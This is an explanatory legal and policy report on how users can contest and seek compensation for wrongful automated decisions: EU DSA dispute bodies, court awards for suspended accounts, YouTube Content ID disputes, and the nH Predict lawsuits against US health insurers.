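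These percentages include both the rulings against a platform that it carried out and the cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so that nothing had to change. They are therefore not compliance rates. If a body rules for the platform in 7 of 100 cases and for the user in 93, and the platform carries out 6 of those 93 rulings, the published rate is 13 per cent, although the platform has followed about 6 per cent of the decisions against it.

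A more useful measure for someone deciding whether to bring a dispute is how often complainants got what they asked for, including when the platform conceded before a ruling. This rate was 69 per cent at TikTok, 53 per cent at LinkedIn and below 7 per cent across Meta's platforms.

The Austrian body's experience fits this pattern. RTR's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026) reports that about 44 per cent of its applications concerned Facebook and Instagram, but at the end of January 2026 it still had no way to work with Meta on individual cases. RTR could work with some companies that had fewer disputes. It found TikTok efficient and Google pleasant to deal with. The dating services Hinge and Tinder answered promptly, supplied all the information it needed and reported whether they would carry out its decisions.

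Many cases never need a ruling because the platform corrects its decision early. This happened in 35.8 per cent of the cases User Rights completed. One platform did this in more than half of its cases, and another in only about 2 per cent. An early correction is probably best for everyone, since the user gets the account back sooner and the platform may pay a lower fee.

### The platforms' objections

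Some of the platforms' complaints are reasonable. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, objects in its *Recommendations on out-of-court dispute settlement bodies* (2024) that the law doesn't define the required expertise or reasonable fees. It warns that users could take the same complaint to several bodies, or organised groups could flood them with cases, while the platform paid for each one. The association wants users to go through the platform's own appeal first. It also wants common privacy standards, because sending a body someone's posts means sharing personal data.

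YouTube sent Appeals Centre Europe no content during the centre's first ten months, citing privacy. As a result, the centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025). Hughes told Jahangir that the centre complied fully with EU data protection law, that Meta, TikTok and Pinterest had signed data-sharing agreements much faster, and that YouTube had gone silent for long periods. YouTube has since signed an agreement and sent its first content, which suggests the privacy problem was solvable.

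Platforms and dispute bodies still disagree about scope. YouTube maintains that comments fall outside the DSA, and some platforms argue that Article 21 does not cover bans for repeatedly sharing material that may break the rules. Appeals Centre Europe is concerned about YouTube's position and rejects the argument about bans as incorrect. The uncertainty also affects dispute bodies. User Rights turned away 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received, about half of those because they fell outside Article 21.

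The fees also raise a question about independence, because a body paid for each case benefits from attracting more cases, and users will prefer a body that tends to agree with them. In its *Information Note re the decision to certify the Appeals Centre Europe* (2025), the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, says it checked that the centre's fees did not exceed its costs and that staff pay did not depend on the number or outcome of disputes. It also examined the centre's start-up grant, which came from a trust that Meta had set up to fund its Oversight Board, and concluded that the centre was independent of Meta.

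These checks protect the person deciding a case better than they protect the institution, which needs enough cases to survive. ADR Center charges its decision fee even if the platform believes the dispute is outside Article 21, so it can rule on its own authority to hear a case and then bill the platform. RTR charges no standard fee when a dispute falls outside the compulsory procedure, which seems fairer. Even so, Appeals Centre Europe doesn't appear to simply side with users, since it rejected about two-thirds of the account challenges it could properly review.

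### When a user can claim money

Article 54 of the DSA, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, gives users a right to seek compensation for "any damage or loss suffered due to an infringement" of the platform's duties. National law governs much of the detail. A claimant must show that the platform broke the DSA and that the breach caused them damage or loss. Reed Smith's *Litigation Lunchbreak* (2024) warned companies that the article could become a basis for mass lawsuits.

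A platform can make a wrong moderation decision without breaking the DSA. The law requires platforms to apply their terms carefully, objectively and proportionately, but a careful reviewer can still misjudge a post. A platform can also break the law by giving no reasons for a suspension that the user deserved. That user would struggle to claim lost income, because proper reasons would not have prevented the suspension.

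A contract claim may be simpler. If the platform's terms allow it to close accounts only for certain violations, and the user committed none, the closure may be a breach of contract even if the platform made its decision carefully. The two claims can produce different sums. Suppose a platform wrongly closes a shop's account for six weeks, the shop loses about €5,500, and a prompt answer to its complaint would have restored the account after one week. A claim based only on the slow complaint process would cover the last five weeks, or about €4,600, while a successful contract claim could cover all six.

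A user might also claim compensation by arguing that a platform that ignores a dispute body breaches its duty to engage in good faith. Causation would be difficult to prove because the platform could lawfully have rejected the body's decision. The user would have to show that proper engagement would probably have changed the result.

### Judgments in Amsterdam, Bologna and Karlsruhe

In 2023 X restricted the visibility of Danny Mekić's account after he posted about a proposed EU law on child sexual abuse material. Mekić, a Dutch doctoral researcher, paid for X's Premium service. X relied on a term that let it limit users' access to its features, but in July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court held that the term was unfair to consumers and did not bind him, so the restriction was a breach of contract. The court also found that X had broken the DSA by failing to give him proper reasons in time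 and by not offering an effective way to contact it.

Mekić won on nearly every important point and received less than €2. The sum was reasonable for the part of his subscription that X had not delivered, but it did not compensate him for losing readers, and it would not make a large company change anything. The finding that the term was unfair matters much more, because X used the same terms with its other customers.

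The Tribunal of Bologna took a very different approach in March 2021, before the DSA existed. Facebook had deleted a user's personal profile and two pages he ran, without explaining why. It had also permanently erased the data, so an order to restore the profile and pages would have been useless. The court awarded him €14,000: €10,000 for the profile and €2,000 for each page. It based the award on the value of the contacts and social life he had built up there, as he had paid Facebook nothing that could be refunded.

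These two awards differ by a factor of about 7,000, mainly because the Dutch court valued the service and the Italian court valued what the user had created with it. The Italian measure is closer to the real loss but much harder to predict, and another judge could easily have chosen €1,000 or €30,000.

In July 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on two cases in which Facebook had removed posts about migrants as hate speech and temporarily suspended the users. The court held that Facebook could set stricter rules than the criminal law, but that its terms were invalid because they lacked a fair procedure. The terms had to commit Facebook to telling users about a removal, at least afterwards, and about a planned suspension in advance, with reasons and a chance to reply. Because the terms were invalid, the court ordered Facebook to restore the posts without requiring the users to prove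 that it had misread its own hate speech rules. The court awarded no compensation for the time the posts had been missing.

Few other people will go to court. Paddy Leerssen, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Jahangir that most moderation disputes are worth too little to justify the expense. The EU's simplified procedure for cross-border claims of up to €5,000 does not require a lawyer and would suit many individual users. The shop with €5,500 in losses would have to give up €500 of its claim to use it.

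### Why US users rarely get damages

In the United States, most such claims fail at the start. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 statute, bars treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. It is best known for protecting platforms from liability for users' posts, but it also often blocks lawsuits over removals and suspensions, because courts have reasoned that deciding what to remove is part of a publisher's job. A separate provision protects platforms that in good faith remove material they consider objectionable.

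Meghan Murphy, a Canadian journalist, sued Twitter after it permanently suspended her account in 2018 over posts about transgender people. She argued that Twitter had broken its contract and its public promises. A California appeal court ruled against her in 2021, holding that Section 230 barred her claims. It also noted that Twitter's terms allowed it to suspend accounts for any reason or none. In 2024, the Amsterdam court refused to let the company rely on a similarly broad term.

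A US user whose claim survives Section 230 may still recover little. Facebook's standard US terms limit its liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the user paid it in the previous year. The constitutional right to free speech usually does not help either, because it restrains the government, not private companies.

In September 2025 YouTube agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle Donald Trump's lawsuit over the suspension of his channel. A federal judge had dismissed his similar case against Twitter in 2022, so the settlement is weak evidence of what an ordinary user could win at trial.

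Section 230 allows some claims based on a specific promise. In 2009 a federal appeals court let Cecilia Barnes pursue a claim against Yahoo over an employee's alleged personal promise to remove fake profiles that her former boyfriend had posted. The court allowed the claim because it concerned the broken promise, not Yahoo's choices as a publisher. Suspended users can seldom use this argument because the standard terms promise them so little.

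## Disputed advertising money on YouTube

US users can rarely win damages for a wrong removal, but they can recover disputed advertising revenue from YouTube without a lawsuit. YouTube's copyright system, Content ID, lets rights holders claim the advertising revenue from other people's videos. If an uploader disputes a claim, YouTube holds the revenue and later pays it to whoever wins. An uploader who disputes within five days of the claim can recover everything the video earned, but can lose most of it by waiting longer. Nobody compensates uploaders for revenue lost while a video was blocked.

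### From automatic match to lawsuit

Record labels, film studios and other approved rights holders send YouTube reference files, which are copies of their works with ownership details. YouTube explains in its copyright transparency report that it turns each file into a digital fingerprint and scans uploaded videos for matches. When the software finds one, it places a claim on the video and follows the rights holder's advance instruction to block the video, to leave it up and track its audience, or to take the advertising revenue. Rights holders take the revenue in more than 90 per cent of claims.

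The software detects copying but doesn't judge whether it was lawful. The uploader may have a licence, or may be relying on fair use, the US rule that allows some copying for purposes such as criticism. YouTube says it can't settle such questions, so the claimant reviews both the dispute and the appeal against its own claim. YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim* and the transparency report give these stages:

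| Stage | Time limit | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Uploader disputes the claim | None, but delay beyond five days can cost money | The claimant must review it |
| Claimant answers the dispute | 30 days | It releases the claim, reinstates it or requests removal; silence ends the claim |
| Uploader appeals against a reinstated claim | Five days to keep all the revenue on hold | The claimant must review it again |
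| Claimant answers the appeal | 7 days | It releases the claim or files a formal removal request; silence ends the claim |
| Uploader sends a counter-notification after a removal | None given | YouTube checks it and, if satisfied, forwards it |
| Claimant goes to court | 10 business days | Without evidence of legal action, YouTube restores the video |

If a claim blocks a video, the uploader can often skip the dispute and appeal immediately, which cuts the first wait from 30 days to seven.

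Once the uploader appeals, the claimant can keep its claim only by filing a removal request under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US statute that makes people liable for knowingly false requests. A valid request puts a copyright strike on the uploader's channel, and three strikes within 90 days can close the channel. The claimant can schedule the removal for a week later, which gives the uploader time to avoid the strike by cancelling the appeal and leaving the claim on the video.

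### What the uploader gets back

According to YouTube's *Monetization during Content ID disputes*, if an uploader disputes a claim within five days, YouTube holds all the video's revenue from the day the claim began. If the uploader hasn't disputed it by then, YouTube releases that money to the claimant, and a later dispute covers only what the video earns after the dispute is filed.

Suppose a video would earn its uploader $120 a day for the first five days, $40 a day for the next five, and $200 over the following 30 days, or $1,000 in total. A company wrongly claims the video on the day of upload and eventually releases the claim.

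| What happens | Uploader receives | Claimant keeps | Nobody earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The uploader disputes on day 3 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |
| The uploader disputes after ten days | $200 | $800 | $0 |
| The claim blocks the video for five days | $400 | $0 | $600 |
| The claim blocks the video for 30 days | $67 | $0 | $933 |

The uploader who waited ten days won her dispute but lost 80 per cent of the money. She could try to recover the $800 from the claimant, which had no right to it, but few people would sue for that amount.

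Blocking is worse because there is no revenue to hold. The last two rows also assume that viewers will still be interested when the video returns, which is unlikely for a report on last night's match. According to YouTube's *Check the status of your claims*, YouTube won't enforce a disputed claim until the claimant has reviewed it, so disputing quickly should shorten a block. But YouTube blocks Shorts (its vertical clips) that are one to three minutes long for as long as they have any active claim, according to its *Learn about Content ID claims*. YouTube has also begun handling complaints about AI-generated likenesses through the same menu as copyright claims. These complaints can block a video but offer no option to share revenue, according to Rijo (2026) in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*.

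German copyright law is meant to prevent this loss. It presumes that some short extracts, including up to 15 seconds of music, are lawful in videos that combine them with other content. The extracts stay online until the rights holder wins a complaint, so the rights holder bears any loss caused by the delay.

YouTube's decision to hold the money during a dispute was an improvement. When it announced the change in 2016, it acknowledged that disputed videos had been earning nothing for anyone, often on the days they drew the most views. Holding the revenue also keeps the claimant from using it during the dispute, whereas Michigan's unemployment agency seized tax refunds before it had answered people's protests.

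But a claimant has little reason to answer quickly. In a small experiment with Beethoven recordings, Berkowitz (2023) disputed 29 claims. Claimants released eight of them and let the other 21 expire after 30 days. At 5 per cent annual interest, a month's delay in receiving $1,000 costs only about $4, so the delay matters mainly to people who need the money soon, for example to pay rent.

### Claims and disputes since 2021

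YouTube processed 2,502,941,368 Content ID claims in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of them and won about two-thirds of those disputes. Tubefilter (2021) gives the figures from YouTube's first report, and TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* gives most of the 2024 figures.

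| Period | Claims | Share disputed | Disputes resolved for the uploader |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2021 | 723 million | 0.51% | 60% |
| Second half of 2023 | 1.02 billion | 0.41% | 66% |
| 2024 | 2.2 billion | About 0.54% | 70% |
| 2025 | 2.5 billion | 0.51% | 67% |

Software made 99.69 per cent of these claims in 2024, and rights holders made the rest by hand.

Successful disputes nearly doubled, from an annual rate of 4.4 million in early 2021 to 8.7 million in 2025, because the number of claims grew while the share that uploaders dispute hardly changed. An uploader also wins if the claimant doesn't reply, so not every win means that the claim was wrong.

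### Does a low dispute rate mean the claims are accurate?

Rights holders can point out that 99.5 per cent of Content ID claims go undisputed. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *YouTube’s first Copyright Transparency Report 2021* concludes from such figures that the rate of unjustified claims appears very low. In 2025, about 0.35 per cent of all claims were successfully disputed. Most claims are plausibly correct, since people upload a lot of other people's music and film.

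Uploaders also dispute automatic claims less often than manual ones (0.54 per cent against 1.13 per cent in 2024). This difference is weaker evidence of the software's accuracy than it appears because, as YouTube explains, rights holders use manual claims for videos the software missed. These include videos that use a work only briefly, and brief uses are more likely to be lawful.

Kluwer Copyright Blog's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* (2021) argues that 2.2 million successful disputes in six months is already a serious problem, and that research on takedown systems suggests few wronged users complain. The dispute process gives them reasons not to. YouTube warns that repeated or malicious abuse of disputes can lead to penalties against a channel, and an uploader who appeals risks a strike. EFF, a US digital rights group, adds that video makers depend largely on YouTube, so they can't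 easily take their work elsewhere.

YouTube's figures for the second half of 2023 fit this explanation. Claimants rejected 1.4 million disputes, and uploaders appealed against only 6 per cent of those rejections. Yet 54 per cent of appeals succeeded, and the rate had risen to 75 per cent by 2025. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who give up, but it's hard to believe that nearly all of the other 1.3 million disputes were unfounded. In 84 per cent of failed appeals, the uploader cancelled the appeal or deleted the video, which avoids a strike.

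Failed appeals led to 13,486 removals in that period, or about one for every 317 disputes and direct appeals, so the danger may be smaller than uploaders think. But the number is low partly because so many people gave up, and someone who earns a living from a channel may reasonably refuse to risk it over $50.

Some uploaders leave claims undisputed for reasons other than fear. An uploader who earns nothing from a video loses no income when the claimant runs advertisements on it. YouTube also warns people about likely claims before they publish, and the dispute figures don't include those who respond by cutting out a lawful clip.

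*Out of Tune*, an independent test by Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, avoids some of these problems. They uploaded several thousand private videos and compared Content ID's response with what copyright law allowed. The system claimed about 45 per cent of the videos it should have left alone and missed about 45 per cent of those it should have claimed. The researchers attribute the wrong claims to "copyright trolls", people who claim rights they don't have, and consider the matching technology itself advanced.

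The share of YouTube's claims that are wrong may be far below 45 per cent, because it depends on how many uploads contain music that someone has the right to claim. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 uploads contain such music and 100 do not. At the rates in the test, Content ID would make 495 correct claims and 45 wrong ones, so about 8 per cent of its claims would be wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 uploads were free of claimable music, the figure would be under 1 per cent. The dispute rate doesn't show how many uploads contain claimable music.

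### What a wrong claim costs the claimant

A claimant that loses a dispute gives up the held revenue and usually pays nothing more. The uploader has spent time on the dispute and may have lost the first days' income. YouTube presumably keeps its own share of the advertising revenue whoever wins.

YouTube limits abuse of Content ID mainly by restricting who can use it. Only 7,626 rights holders had access in 2025, and 4,454 used it. YouTube reviews their access regularly and can move them to a less powerful tool. Restricting access seems to prevent some abuse. YouTube judged more than 6 per cent of removal requests made through its public web form to be likely false claims of ownership, over ten times the rate for its other tools. It also closes tens of thousands of accounts a year for attempted abuse.

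A single bad reference file can affect thousands of videos. A news channel once submitted footage of a Mars rover that NASA had put in the public domain, and Content ID then made claims against other broadcasters and even NASA's own channel. YouTube looks for such files and asks the rights holder to review them. If it removes one, it releases every claim based on that file, including those that nobody disputed. But under its payment rules, YouTube promises to return only money held during a dispute, so uploaders who never objected would apparently not recover what the claimant had already received.

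Fraudulent claims can lead to prison. In 2021 US prosecutors charged two men with falsely claiming the rights to more than 50,000 songs and collecting over $20 million through Content ID. Both later pleaded guilty. But prosecutors will seldom pursue a company over one video.

In October 2026, YouTube removed musician Samantha Shokin's own recording of a Bulgarian folk song after Media Nov Records, a music distributor, filed a formal removal request rather than a Content ID claim. *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (Gault, 2026) reports that her recording was about five years old and that the company had existed only since 2025. TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026) reports that her two counter-notifications failed and the company ignored her messages. When a reporter contacted the company, it asked Shokin to prove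 ownership, then withdrew its request minutes later. In late 2023, YouTube accepted fewer than a quarter of the counter-notifications it received.

Section 512(f) of the DMCA makes anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material infringes copyright liable for the damages, including lawyers' fees, that result when a platform relies on the statement and removes the material. The same rule applies to an uploader who lies in a counter-notification.

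The leading case, Lenz v. Universal, shows how hard this remedy is to use. In 2007 Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song. A Universal employee, not software, selected it for removal, and YouTube restored it about six weeks later. Lenz sued Universal, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that a copyright owner must consider fair use before requesting a removal. But an owner who honestly believes the use is unlawful isn't liable, even if that belief is unreasonable. The court said Lenz could seek nominal damages without proving a financial loss. The parties settled in 2018.

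The judges originally suggested that algorithms could be a good-faith way to consider fair use in large numbers of videos. They deleted that passage when they amended their opinion in 2016, so it is still unclear how a company that relies on software meets this duty.

Proving what a claimant knew is difficult, and most videos earn too little to justify the attempt. Media Nov told Shokin it held "certain rights relating to the relevant musical content", so she would have to show that it knew its complaint was false. Her video took four years to reach 125,000 views, so losing it for a month probably cost her little advertising money. In a rare successful case in 2015, a court awarded about $25,000 against a man who had used a false notice to remove a student journalist's article. About $22,000 of that was for lawyers' fees and $960 was for the student's own lost time. The defendant had not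 appeared in court, so nobody had to rebut a claim that he had acted honestly.

Section 512(f) probably doesn't cover an ordinary Content ID claim, because the claim is part of YouTube's private system and isn't a notice under the statute. The damages must also result from removing or disabling access to the material, and a company that wrongly takes the advertising revenue usually leaves the video online. The uploader who lost $800 by disputing late would therefore need another legal basis for getting it back.

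## Algorithm-assisted denials of care by US health insurers

When a US health insurer wrongly refuses to pay for treatment, the patient usually has a clear right to have the treatment covered. The right to claim compensation for the harm of going without it depends largely on who provides the insurance. Most people insured through a private employer can't claim it. Insurers now use software in many of these decisions. The best-known lawsuit, Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth, concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how much care patients need after leaving hospital. Three years after the case began, no court has decided whether the tool was making the decisions.

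### What nH Predict does and who decides

Insurers often require patients to get approval before treatment (prior authorisation), and they may review a long stay while it continues. Software can approve simple requests, flag others for staff to examine, or predict what a patient will need. Some software, such as Cigna's PxDx system, only applies fixed rules. PxDx checks whether a test matches the patient's diagnosis.

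nH Predict works from past cases. It belongs to naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought in 2020 and that reviews stays in skilled nursing facilities, where patients receive daily nursing or therapy. The tool compares a new patient with similar people in a database of about six million and estimates how much care the patient will need, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Potter is a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry.

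Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter writes that UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Lokken had a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to traditional Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The government pays Medicare Advantage insurers a largely fixed amount per member, so they can make more money by spending less on care.

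According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth relied on the estimates instead of doctors' judgement and threatened to dismiss staff who didn't follow the estimates. Potter adds that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length, which is less than five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days. If the target was an average across many patients, staff could have kept one patient longer and still met it, but only by discharging others sooner.

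UnitedHealth says doctors make every decision to refuse care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) calls nH Predict a "care support tool" that helps people plan. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not refuse it. If they can't tell whether care is necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 doctors. Humana's *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2025) gives much the same response to a separate lawsuit over the same tool.

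Both accounts could be partly true. A doctor may sign every refusal while the software influences whose care is reviewed and when, much as Dutch officials used a risk model to choose which parents to investigate. If the doctors nearly always agree with the prediction, their review adds little. The most useful evidence would be how often they approved care beyond the predicted date.

A Senate investigation found in 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care had more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing supports the plaintiffs, but naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, and the pandemic disrupted normal reviews in 2020, so the increase doesn't show how much nH Predict contributed.

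### Where the Lokken case stands

People with a Medicare dispute normally have to complete Medicare's appeals before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs had done so. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim let them continue anyway. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that got close to the final stage, so that hardly anyone could reach a court. Tunheim had to assume this was true when he ruled. He also accepted that paying for care later could not undo the injuries of patients who had gone without it.

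He then dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law, which overrides state law on the same subject, already governs which care insurers must cover and how they decide. The dismissed claims included unjust enrichment, insurance bad faith and claims under three states' statutes. Two contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents said that its clinical staff and physicians made coverage decisions. A court can decide whether the company kept that promise without deciding what Medicare should cover. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, sees the ruling as part of a growing trend of courts closely examining how far Medicare law overrides other claims.

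Plaintiffs who win on this promise may not receive much compensation. If software made the decisions, UnitedHealth broke its promise even to a patient whom any doctor would have sent home, but that patient lost no care. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) avoids this problem by proposing to measure damages by the extra premium that members paid for a review process they didn't get. Alternatively, the plaintiffs seek compensation for the breach of the plan's terms.

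Basing damages on the premiums members overpaid treats them alike, which should make a class action easier, but it could leave the worst-affected families with very little. Suppose a member paid $40 a month for three years and the use of software made the plan worth 10 per cent less. She would recover $144, while eleven months of nursing care at an assumed $12,000 a month would have cost her family $132,000. Many Medicare Advantage plans charge no premium of their own, so their members would have no plan premium to recover.

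UnitedHealth also objects to this measure under the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents courts from awarding damages that would revise a price a regulator has approved. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let the company add this defence in September 2026 (*Minute Entry*, 2026) but has not decided whether the defence is valid.

The plaintiffs have had more success in obtaining evidence. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether it was meant to replace doctors' decisions, what savings the company expected from buying naviHealth, and how it rewarded its coordinators. UnitedHealth doesn't have to disclose the source code or the underlying data. The plaintiffs can investigate how staff used the tool, but will find it harder to test whether its predictions were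 accurate. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that the court later gave the company until 29 April to produce the documents, some of them nearly nine years old.

UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) admits that Lokken appealed and that his plan did not cover his later care, but denies any liability. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Elkins gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status and expected the case to be ready for trial around December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). The court has since changed parts of the timetable. Georgetown Law's list of filings, which runs to 18 September, shows no ruling on class-action status.

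The related cases are also unresolved. In its *Memorandum Opinion & Order*, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky dismissed only part of the case against Humana. The plaintiffs suing Cigna allege that PxDx let doctors reject claims in batches, at about one a second. Cigna says it uses simple sorting technology to speed up payments. The *Minute Order* (2026) in that case gave Cigna until 23 December to oppose class-action status.

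### What happens to 100 denials

Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorisation decisions in 2023 and refused 3.2 million requests, or about 6 per cent, according to figures from the health research organisation KFF that Potter cites. Patients or their doctors appealed against about 12 per cent of the refusals, and more than 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded. For every 100 denials, that means roughly:

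| What happened | Number of denials |
|---|---|
| Nobody appealed | 88 |
| An appeal succeeded | 10 |
| An appeal failed | 2 |

These figures cover all kinds of treatment and do not show which denials involved an algorithm or how many of the 88 unchallenged denials were wrong. An audit by the inspector general of the federal health department, published in 2022, gives some indication of how often denials are wrong. Reviewers examined a random sample of denials by 15 of the largest insurers and found that 13 per cent of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules.

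At that rate, 13 of the 100 denials would have been wrong, not far above the 10 that insurers reversed. But these may not be the same cases. As with the online platforms, some appeals succeed on new evidence, and many wronged people never appeal. The audit also used cases from June 2019, a month before naviHealth started reviewing care for UnitedHealth.

The claim that nH Predict has a "90 per cent error rate" comes from the lawsuit. The plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed, and that more than 90 per cent of challenged denials were reversed. Out of 1,000 denials, that would mean two appeals, both probably successful, and 998 denials that nobody had checked. UnitedHealth disputes the allegations. Even if the figures are right, they are strong evidence that people should appeal but very weak evidence about the tool's accuracy.

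### What a wrongly refused patient can recover

Different laws apply to patients with the same illness and the same wrongful denial:

| Source of insurance | Law that mainly applies | What a successful patient can generally get |
|---|---|---|
| Private employer | ERISA, a federal statute | The benefit owed and, if the court chooses, legal fees |
| Policy bought individually, or a state or local government employer | State law | The benefit and, in many states, damages for further harm |
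| Medicare Advantage | Federal Medicare law | Coverage of the care, with some contract claims still possible |

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), passed mainly to protect workers' pensions, also governs private employers' health plans. Section 502 lets a member sue for benefits due under the plan and lets the court award reasonable legal fees. The section doesn't mention compensation for a worsened illness, lost earnings or distress.

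In Pilot Life v. Dedeaux (1987), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that ERISA barred workers from using state law to fill this gap. Everate Dedeaux had injured his back at work, and his insurer repeatedly stopped and restarted his disability payments. He sued in Mississippi for the distress this caused and for punitive damages. The court reasoned that Congress had deliberately limited the remedies because it also wanted to encourage employers to offer benefits.

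In Aetna v. Davila (2004), the Supreme Court applied the same rule to refusals of medical care. Juan Davila's insurer wouldn't pay for the arthritis drug his doctor had prescribed, so he took a cheaper one and had a severe reaction. Ruby Calad went home after surgery because her insurer refused to cover a longer hospital stay, then returned with complications. Both sued under a Texas law that made insurers liable for careless treatment decisions. The Court unanimously ruled against them. It said they could have paid for the care themselves and claimed the money back, or asked a court for an urgent order. Those are poor options for someone who can't afford the treatment or has only hours to find a lawyer. Justice Ginsburg agreed that the law required this result but urged Congress and the Court to reconsider it.

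Calad never received the extra days in hospital, so there was no bill for the insurer to reimburse. A patient like her could prove that her plan covered the care and still receive nothing. Under another Supreme Court decision, in 2011, courts can sometimes order other payments when a plan's managers breach their duties, but judges have disagreed about how far this extends. Many plans also give the insurer discretion to interpret their terms, and a court will then usually uphold any reasonable refusal, even one it would not have made itself.

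State bad-faith law is much more generous. An insurer acts in bad faith if it refuses a valid claim without a reasonable basis, though some states also require proof that the insurer knew it had no reasonable basis or didn't care whether it had one. In California, a patient who proves bad faith can recover financial losses and compensation for distress. Punitive damages there require clear and convincing proof of malice, oppression or fraud. State law doesn't guarantee full compensation either, because an honest mistake is not enough to prove bad faith and some states allow only smaller remedies.

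Medicare's appeals are designed to restore coverage quickly. When an insurer plans to end care in a nursing facility, the patient can ask an independent organisation to review the decision. A patient who loses can ask the same organisation to reconsider, then appeal to an administrative law judge and then to the Medicare Appeals Council. A patient who wins early may stay in the facility, which is worth more than compensation later. But none of these reviewers awards damages for a fall at home or for the weeks a family spent fighting the decision.

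### Does paying only the benefit make wrongful denial cheap?

If an insurer wrongly refuses 100 treatments that cost $10,000 each, and ten patients appeal and win, it pays $100,000 and keeps $900,000. If all 100 patients appealed and won, it would pay $1 million, which it owed from the start. Apart from the cost of handling appeals and any legal fees a court awards, the insurer can't end up worse off than if it had approved every request.

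An appeals court recognised this problem in 1992, in Corcoran v. United HealthCare. United HealthCare had approved part-time nursing at home for Florence Corcoran's high-risk pregnancy instead of the hospital stay her doctor recommended. The fetus died while no nurse was on duty. The judges held that ERISA barred the parents' claim, but warned that plans might now bear no financial cost for bad medical decisions that benefited them.

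Damages for further harm would not necessarily solve this. If each of the ten successful patients also received $40,000 in such damages, the insurer would still keep $500,000. Cooter and Porat's formula would give each of them $90,000 on top of the benefit. Punitive damages could reach that level, but they are unpredictable and few patients get them.

The temptation to refuse care is sometimes weaker than this arithmetic implies. A patient whose condition worsens may need more expensive treatment later, and unhappy members can leave. Many large employers also pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. The insurer then doesn't directly keep the savings from refusing care, though it may want to show the employer that costs are low.

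The main argument for limiting damages is that insurers would pass the cost on through higher premiums, and might approve ineffective treatment to avoid being sued. In 1993, for example, a California jury awarded $89 million against the insurer Health Net for refusing to cover a bone marrow transplant for Nelene Fox, who had breast cancer. Other insurers increasingly paid for the procedure, partly because they feared similar verdicts. Clinical trials later found that it worked no better than ordinary chemotherapy.

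Letting patients sue employer health plans for damages seems likely to have a fairly small effect on premiums. In 2001, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that one leading bill to allow such suits would raise premiums by about 4 per cent, with less than one percentage point coming from the new liability, or under $90 on a $9,000 annual premium. That estimate is old, and it was only a forecast.

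Research on car insurance suggests that insurers respond to the threat of wider damages. Browne, Pryor and Puelz (2004), in *The Effect of Bad-Faith Laws on First-Party Insurance Claims Decisions*, found that insurers paid their own customers more for accident claims in states that allowed bad-faith lawsuits. Asmat and Tennyson (2014), in *Does the Threat of Insurer Liability for "Bad Faith" Affect Insurance Settlements?*, found that underpayment was less likely in such states. It is less clear that these results apply to medical care, where paying for an unnecessary procedure can harm the patient as well as cost money.

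### New rules on algorithms

Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and to have a suitably qualified health professional review any refusal on medical grounds. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, said in February 2024 that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict the length of a stay, but can't end care based on that prediction alone and must assess the patient's actual condition. The rules and guidance address almost exactly the conduct alleged in Lokken, but they don't give patients a new right to compensation.

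A second set of federal rules took effect in 2026. Medicare Advantage insurers must generally decide urgent requests within 72 hours and standard ones within seven days, give a specific reason for each refusal, and publish their approval, denial and appeal rates. They do not have to report which decisions involved an algorithm. In 2025 CMS declined to adopt a separate proposal on these insurers' use of AI. Two senators have since demanded records from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers about their use of AI to refuse post-hospital care, according to Becker's *UnitedHealth Group in the headlines*.

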